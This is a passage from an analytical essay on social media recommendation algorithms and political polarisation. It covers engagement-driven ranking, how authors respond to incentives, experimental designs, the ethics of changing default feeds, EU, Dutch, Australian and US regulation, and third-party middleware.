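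Posts from the accounts people followed broadly matched their values, with a correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values. The table compares Democrats and Republicans.

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
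| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of people's actions, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest that the mismatch arises because people who reply to objectionable posts are shown more of them. If they are right, someone who posts can gain more from starting an argument with opponents than from quiet approval from supporters.

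The study did not test that explanation experimentally, and the evidence on replies is limited. The data on users' own behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the data include only about 65 replies. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that he did not know why Democrats were more affected. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result when it says that users engage more with content they disagree with. Users' likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched their values.

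The researchers have also made a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values. It could help the people who install it, but people who post would still benefit from provoking replies unless a large share of X's users installed it.

X may since have changed those rewards. *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that X's former head of product said recommendations of ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude since the study's results came out. If they fell that much across the platform, researchers could check whether authors now write differently.

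### Whether authors follow the rewards

The best-known case of people changing what they post in response to a new ranking followed Facebook's 2018 change, Meaningful Social Interactions. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* uses this change as a case study. Facebook wanted people to spend less time passively watching videos and more time talking to friends and family, so it favoured posts that started conversations. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on leaked company documents, that a substantial comment could count 30 times as much as a like.

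According to the Journal, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing well and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm.

These accounts come from people with reasons to blame Facebook, and there was no comparison group. But the change reached everyone's feed, so it altered the rewards for posting in a way that no trial on a few thousand users could. Facebook meant the change to improve relationships, but it apparently rewarded arguments.

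Other evidence suggests that people who post can resist such rewards. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed over 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 American elections. Tweets on divisive subjects such as guns and abortion got much more engagement than those on the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly wrote about the issues voters cared about most. Even those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely than other candidates to raise them.

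This counts against the idea that politicians simply chase engagement, but it concerns what candidates discuss, not how. A candidate can write about health care every day and still insult the other party each time. Candidates also have to answer to voters, whereas a publisher that depends on traffic may have less reason to hold back.

Ramaswamy and Bailey think part of the explanation is that divisive subjects earn less engagement the more often a candidate returns to them. If hostility works the same way, a politician's tenth hostile post might get 1,050 views instead of 1,200. Demoting hostile posts for about 10% of users would then make that post less rewarding than a civil one. A moderately popular tool could therefore discourage constant hostility, though not the occasional insult. They caution, however, that divisive subjects usually did better even when candidates used them heavily.

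People who post may also take time to respond. *From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews evidence that likes teach people to share attention-grabbing material and that this can become a habit. People with this habit might keep posting insults for some time after insults stopped being rewarded, so even a trial that covered everyone could end before their behaviour changed.

### Simulated platforms

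Simulations let researchers change the feed for everyone at once and observe the effects. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), language models played users with invented biographies, who could post, repost and follow each other. Echo chambers formed, a small elite received most of the attention, and extreme voices had an advantage. The six remedies tested, including chronological feeds and bridging-based ranking, brought modest improvements at best, and some made one of the problems worse.

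The result is a useful warning that part of the problem may come from how people share posts and gain followers, which a new ranking doesn't change. But the simulation measured the shape of a network, not dislike of the other party. Its simulated users also had no elections to win or salaries to earn. A language model can imitate how a partisan writes but may not respond to losing readers as a politician or a newspaper would, and a platform needs to predict that response. Germano and colleagues' model is easier to inspect because its assumptions are explicit, but they still need to be checked against real behaviour.

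### Gaming the score and leaving

People may learn to write posts that get a high bridging score without becoming less hostile. A ranker that promotes posts with signs of curiosity, for example, could promote one that begins "I'm curious why Democrats hate families". A score based on real approval from both parties is harder to game, because opponents would have to like the post. If a language model predicts their approval instead, people can work out what the model scores highly.

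Platforms can respond by updating the score or changing what authors earn. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how X uses its AI system, Grok, to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement. Removing the payment could discourage people who provoke others for money, but it would do little to deter politicians, who want votes.

Hostile authors and their fans could also move to another platform. If the average thermometer gap on a platform is 50 points, and the tenth of users with an average gap of 80 leave, the average among those who stay is 46.7. The platform would appear to have reduced polarisation by 3.3 points, more than twice the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's estimate, although nobody's feelings had changed. Researchers evaluating a platform-wide change therefore have to keep surveying the people who leave.

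The small drop in time spent in that trial is only partly reassuring about this, because the participants were mainly readers whose own posts still reached an ordinary audience. An author who loses half her views has a much stronger reason to move to another platform.

### Randomising communities and authors

To measure these effects, a platform can randomly assign whole communities, such as regions or groups of users who mostly follow each other, to the old or the new ranking. Most of a local newspaper's or mayor's readers would then be under the same ranking, giving the newspaper or mayor a reason to adapt to it. Researchers could compare what authors write and how readers feel in the two sets of communities.

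The platform could learn more by giving the new ranking to no users in some communities, a third of users in others and all users in the rest. It could then compare users who don't have the new ranking in the one-third communities with users in communities where nothing changed. Any difference would be a spillover. The three levels would also show whether authors change gradually as coverage rises or only once it is high.

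Such experiments need many more people, because members of a community tend to resemble each other. The number required grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people surveyed in each community and ρ is the share of the variation in their answers that comes from differences between communities. With 1,000 people in each community and a ρ of just 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then take about 385,000 people in 385 communities, instead of 35,000 people assigned individually. Surveying fewer people in each of many more communities would reduce the total.

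A smaller experiment could study incentives by randomising authors. The platform could tell randomly chosen authors that it will demote their hostile posts for all readers, then compare what they write with other authors' posts. Each chosen author would face the full effect of demotion, even if the experiment included only a few thousand authors. The experiment would not show what happens when every author faces the same rule, and demoting one candidate's hostile posts but not a rival's during an election would be unfair.

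Outside researchers can't run either kind of experiment without a platform's help, and Li and colleagues note that platforms increasingly restrict that help. New laws may provide some evidence. Hutchinson describes Australia's plan to make chronological feeds the default as a possible test case for other countries. Researchers could compare Australian politicians' posts before and after the change with those of politicians in similar countries. They should expect smaller changes in posts by international authors, since an American commentator with 5% of her audience in Australia would have little reason to change how she writes.

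## Who should decide what people see

Even if a platform could prove that a new ranking made people less hostile, it would still have to justify its right to make the change to users who questioned it. Experiments can measure how much a feed changes people's feelings, but whether a company may set out to change them is a moral question. People who prefer optional tools and people who prefer ranking changes disagree largely about consent, responsibility and power, so better trials would settle only part of their disagreement.

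### The case for leaving it to users

The simplest argument for optional tools has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Adults are entitled to choose what political information they read.
2. A ranking change makes that choice for them, while an optional tool leaves it with them.
3. Platforms should therefore offer tools and leave the ranking alone.

Few people would reject the first premise, that individuals should have control over what they see. Chanel Contos, whose group Teach Us Consent campaigned for Australia's new law on feeds, told Channel 4 News that she wanted to bring autonomy "back into the hands of individuals". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave the idea legal weight in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), which treats users' freedom to gather information as part of freedom of expression.

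The second premise is weaker because it applies equally to the feeds people already have. Bits of Freedom, the Dutch digital rights group that brought that case, complained that Meta keeps its recommender systems largely secret and that users cannot understand them. If Anna never chose the current ranking, a new one takes no choice away from her. She can still fairly demand to know about the change and to be able to refuse it.

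The charge of manipulation is more serious. On a common view, we manipulate people when we change their feelings in a way that bypasses their judgement, and this is wrong even if it makes them kinder. A ranking secretly designed to make Anna feel warmer towards her opponents seems to do this. She could easily miss it, since about three quarters of participants in the experiment on hostile posts did not notice the extension affecting their feeds. But those participants had agreed to be in a study, and Stray and colleagues also obtained informed consent from theirs. A platform that applied such a ranking to everyone would not have that consent, unless we count acceptance of terms of service that hardly anyone reads.

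Demoting insults may or may not bypass Anna's judgement, depending on how accurate it makes her picture of the other party. Suppose 3% of what its supporters write is insulting, but insults attract so many replies that they make up 30% of the opposing posts in her feed. Cutting them to 3% would give her better evidence about her opponents, and if she then disliked them less, her judgement would be working properly. Hiding every insult would mislead her by making her opponents seem more civil than they are. Doing either secretly is objectionable, because she could not check which one the platform had done.

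Moving one person's feelings by a point or two is trivial, but a company that does it to a hundred million voters is exercising political influence, and voters cannot remove its executives. The same software can also increase hostility. Adding hostile posts to people's feeds made them colder towards the other party, and turning on X's algorithm moved opinions to the right. So it is reasonable to worry about what a company would do with permission to adjust political feelings. But if no company should choose a political direction, that is also an objection to the direction its current ranking favours. The argument therefore supports outside audits, or letting other organisations do the ranking, more than it supports leaving the feed as it is.

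### The case for changing the ranking

Defenders of ranking changes point out that every feed has to put some post first, and any order helps some authors and hurts others. Even a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often. In DiResta and Kramer's article, the designers of MySky write that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place". A company that knows this and keeps its present order has made a decision, and it is responsible for the foreseeable results.

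One reply is that intentions matter. A company that ranks for engagement does not usually want to make anyone hostile, whereas one that ranks to reduce hostility is trying to change how its users feel. We judge a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness differently from one who drugs a patient to keep him quiet. But this difference matters less once a company knows that its ranking makes users hostile and continues to profit from it. A platform can also avoid much of the objection by demoting insults simply because they are insults, as newspapers reject abusive letters without trying to change how their readers feel.

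Optional tools also put the work on individuals. A contributor to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* argues that "a toggle most people will never find is not a real control". The contributor would make the safer setting the default and limit what ranking systems may optimise for. The low uptake of tools hidden in menus supports this argument. With a prominent prompt, people wouldn't have to search for the tool, but they would still have to understand the options, and they may stop considering such prompts if they see too many.

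Some of the harm also falls on people who cannot prevent it. Someone who enjoys insulting his opponents has little reason to turn on a calmer feed. The people he insults can filter their own feeds, but they cannot control what his friends read about them. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's liberty to prevent harm to others, and by that principle a taste for hostile posts deserves less protection than a taste for holiday photos. But the harm done by any one reader's feed is small and indirect, so it could more easily justify a calmer default that readers can turn off than a calmer feed that they cannot.

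It is also unproven that the people most affected by hostile content are the least likely to opt out of it. In Liu and colleagues' trial of political sliders, people who started with the most extreme articles moved towards milder ones. This is some evidence against the claim, but the system kept prompting them to use the sliders, and the articles were news stories rather than insults. The claim is more plausible for people who write abuse than for people who only read it.

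### Two test cases

A platform could announce that it will rank insults lower, explain why, and let anyone restore the old order with one tap, a choice the app would remember. This would address most of the complaint about autonomy and remove the secrecy that made the change look like manipulation. Many people would dismiss the notice without reading it, so their acceptance would be partly inertia, as with most nudges. The complaint about power would remain, because the company would still have decided what the default feed should favour.

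Suppose a panel labelled "See the other side" appears in everyone's feed until they switch it off. Users didn't ask for it, even if the company calls it a tool, so anyone who objects to unrequested ranking changes should object to the panel too. It does have one advantage over the announced ranking, because Anna can see exactly which posts the company has added but can't see which insults the company has moved down.

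| Complaint | Secret ranking change | Announced change with an easy exit | Labelled panel, on by default | Labelled panel, off by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users did not choose it | Yes | Yes, but they can refuse | Yes, but they can refuse | No |
| Users cannot see what changed | Yes | They know the rule but not which posts it moved | No | No |
| The company picks the direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for people who use the panel |
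| Users have to act to get the benefit | No | No | No | Yes |

Announcing a change instead of making it secretly removes a serious objection and keeps most of the benefit, since most people will probably keep the default. Turning the panel off by default also removes the objection about consent, but the panel then reaches far fewer people. A platform should consider the strength of the evidence when it weighs consent against reach. A default that demotes abuse, which one field experiment has linked to warmer feelings, is easier to defend than a default that adds opponents' posts, which might make some people more hostile.

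### Whether less hostility is a neutral aim

Stray and colleagues describe rankings like theirs as attempts to create "impartial mediators". Critics can reply that calming a conflict is rarely impartial, because people who want change often need anger to get attention and recruit supporters, while people who are content with how things are lose little by being polite. In his 1963 *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, Martin Luther King made a similar complaint about white moderates who preferred the absence of tension to justice.

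This could happen in a feed without anyone intending it. Suppose a governor cuts school budgets and invites "a constructive conversation about the future of education". A parent replies that the cuts are a disgrace and that everyone should be furious. A ranker that rewards courteous language and penalises moral outrage would rank the governor's post above the parent's, even if the parent was right.

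A ranker that favours content that both parties approve of has a different weakness. A campaign for an unpopular minority might get 2 out of 5 from one party and 1 from the other, and so rank near the bottom. Many causes that most people now support would have scored badly when they began.

The usual reply is that the aim is to reduce hostility, not disagreement. Stray and colleagues call disagreement and conflict a basic feature of democracy, and see a problem when disagreement turns into loyalty to one's own group and hostility to the other. On this view, the parent may call the cuts a disgrace, but a post calling the governor's voters vermin should rank lower. Both sides can follow such a rule without giving up any policy position.

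This is a good answer if the software can tell the two posts apart. The experiment on hostile posts came close to the right standard by demoting only posts that showed several warning signs at once. Penalising outrage in general is harder to justify. A platform could test its ranker on pairs of posts that make the same demand, one aimed at a policy and the other at the people who support it, and check that it demotes only the second.

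An impartial rule can still affect one party more than the other. If software flagged 6% of one party's posts as abusive and 3% of the other's, the rule would demote twice the share of the first party's posts. That would be fair if the posts were abusive, and biased if the software had misread that party's slang. Having supporters of both parties label a sample of posts would help to tell which was happening. A platform should publish the results, and also report whether governments lose less reach than their critics. None of the feed experiments measured that, so their finding that Democrats and Republicans responded similarly does not show whether ranking favours people in power.

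Reducing hostility is therefore not a strictly neutral aim, since it favours some ways of doing politics over others. The rules of conduct in elections, courts and parliaments do the same, but those rules are public and people can contest them. It is fair to ask the same of a feed's rules.

### What the law requires

Most laws on feeds avoid this dispute by giving users a choice instead of telling platforms what to promote. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main example. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in plain language and, if they offer several rankings, to let users switch between them at any time from where the posts appear. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one ranking option that does not rely on profiling.

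The DSA can also affect the default ranking. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest services to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public debate and elections, and list adapting recommender systems as one way to do so. These articles are the part of the Act most likely to lead to a ranking change, though they do not require services to reduce affective polarisation.

The Dutch case shows how much an option's design matters. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but users struggled to find them and could not keep them switched on. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember users' choices when they closed the app or moved to another section (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Meta also had to make the option easy to reach. Jahangir (2025), in *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals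 for Private DSA Enforcement*, reports that the court found the automatic return to the algorithmic feed to be a "dark pattern", a design that interferes with free choice, which Article 25 prohibits.

Bits of Freedom had wanted the change in time for the Dutch election of 29 October. The day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the orders until the end of the year, later noting that the original two-week deadline was unrealistic. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users would have to wait until mid-March. According to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, most Dutch users can now choose between a profiled feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow.

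On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders. It kept the penalty for non-compliance at €100,000 a day but raised the maximum from €5 million to €10 million. The judges rejected a complaint that the small arrow leading to Instagram's other feed was too obscure. Meta had dropped its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA, but it plans to contest that finding in full proceedings. The ruling is provisional and covers only the Netherlands.

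Australia went further when its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. Under the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations or shows the friends and creators they follow. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that this settles which accounts supply the posts but not their order. Hutchinson therefore overstated the plan by describing it as a move to chronological defaults. A platform might still be able to put a followed politician's insult at the top.

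The law has a 12-month transition, and the detailed rules are still to come. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless users asked for them. The communications minister, Anika Wells, rejected that option (Rintoul, *Social media laws*). Asking everyone directly is a reasonable compromise between the two defaults, since people can choose for themselves without having to search for a setting. How well this works will depend largely on what happens to people who close the notice without answering.

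The minister's powers may matter more than the first prompt. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) let her require "user empowerment tools", including control over the kind of content a service recommends. That wording could cover a slider for constructive posts. The draft also classed every feature that selects material using information tied to a user's account as having "negative behavioural impacts", whatever its goal, so a bridging feed would fall in the same category as one that promotes outrage. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) found little to suggest that the draft duty would extend to risks to democracy. Australia's law is therefore mainly a measure for personal choice and safety.

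In the United States, the proposed Filter Bubble Transparency Act would give users an option similar to the EU's. Some states have instead regulated children's feeds. According to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Seeks Public Comment on New Legislation to Protect Minors*, California's SB 976 bars services from giving minors an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. This changes the default feed for children. The law is meant to protect their mental health, so any effect on political hostility would be incidental.

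| Measure | What it requires | Lever | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | Explain rankings and, on the largest services, offer one without profiling | Optional tool | In force |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks, including to elections | Possibly a ranking change | In force |
| Dutch orders against Meta | Remember the user's choice and make it easy to reach | Optional tool | Appeal court upheld them, and Meta plans full proceedings |
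| Australian Digital Duty of Care | Ask users which default feed they want | Between the levers | Passed, with detailed rules to come |
| Filter Bubble Transparency Act | Let users switch to a feed without personal data | Optional tool | Proposed |
| California's SB 976 | Get parental consent for minors' addictive feeds | Ranking change for minors | State must adopt its rules by 1 January 2027 |

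These laws are unlikely to reduce affective polarisation much through the feeds they require, because chronological feeds had no detectable effect on it in the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. The laws make more sense as protections for autonomy, and governments should not promise that they will make politics calmer.

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, the strongest legal objection is that arranging posts is a form of speech. The argument is that a company ranking a feed expresses a view, as editors do when they choose what goes on the front page, so a government that dictates the order interferes with the company's expression. The Supreme Court largely accepted this reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Texas and Florida laws on content moderation. The majority wrote that a state may not override a platform's choices merely to create what it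 considers a better balance of speech. It left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and do not apply any standards set by the company.

A law ordering platforms to promote bridging posts would be very hard to defend under the US Constitution, because officials would be deciding which speech people should see. A law requiring platforms to offer an alternative feed is easier to defend, since the company could keep its own ranking and users would choose whether to switch. Companies can still argue that the government is forcing them to offer a product they don't want. A voluntary ranking change avoids the constitutional problem, but it leaves the company with all the power that worried the critics.

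Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Sarah Henderson, the Australian opposition's communications spokesperson, says the country's new law relies on "undefined concepts of harm" and undermines freedom of expression. Because fines can reach 5% of worldwide turnover, cautious companies might suppress lawful posts. That is a reasonable concern about the general duty to prevent harm, but it applies much less to letting people choose a feed, which removes nothing from the platform. The Dutch judges even treated that choice as protected by readers' freedom of expression, whereas Americans who invoke free speech are usually defending the company that arranges the posts.

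### Middleware

If neither companies nor governments should decide what everyone sees, users could choose third-party services, known as middleware, to rank a platform's content for them. A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed middleware in 2020 as a way to reduce the platforms' political power. A user might pick a feed from a newspaper, a university or a church, while the platform still hosts the posts. MySky already works this way on Bluesky, and its designers hope to bring it to other platforms.

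Middleware addresses the complaint about platforms' power better than a menu of settings does, because the platform no longer chooses the options. Competing services could define constructive posts differently, so a mistake by one would not affect everybody. Middleware is also easier for users than a panel of sliders, since they can choose an organisation they trust and leave the details to it.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a service that ranks Anna's feed has to receive the posts in it. To personalise the ranking, it also needs to know whom she follows and what she likes. Most of this is public on Bluesky, but on Facebook it would include posts that her friends meant only for friends and have not agreed to share with a company she picked. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an outside app collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it.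 Running the third party's ranking software on Anna's phone would reduce the risk, but the phone may be too slow to score hundreds of posts quickly.

Someone also has to pay for the scoring. If each of MySky's 60,000 daily users saw 150 posts a day and a language model scored every post separately for each user, that would be 9 million scores a day. At an invented price of a hundredth of a cent per score, that would cost $900 a day, or about $330,000 a year. If ten users saw each post, scoring it once for all of them would cut the cost to a tenth. The service would still need subscribers, donors or advertisers, and if it depended on advertising, it would have the same reason as the platforms to keep people scrolling.

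For polarisation, the most important objection to user choice is that people may choose partisan filters. A party could run a popular feed that shows the other side only at its worst, and its readers would have consented to it. There is little evidence that ordinary users would choose such feeds in large numbers, and the slider trial found no extra loss of variety among people with more control. But those participants could not subscribe to a ranking designed by their own party. A platform could refuse to host filters that select for hostility, though it would then be judging political content again.

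Even widely used middleware would do little to change what authors write if people's filters had conflicting goals. A politician who lost readers on a feed that favours calm posts could gain them back on one that favours angry posts. Most people would probably never choose a filter, so the platform would still decide what they see unless the law said otherwise.
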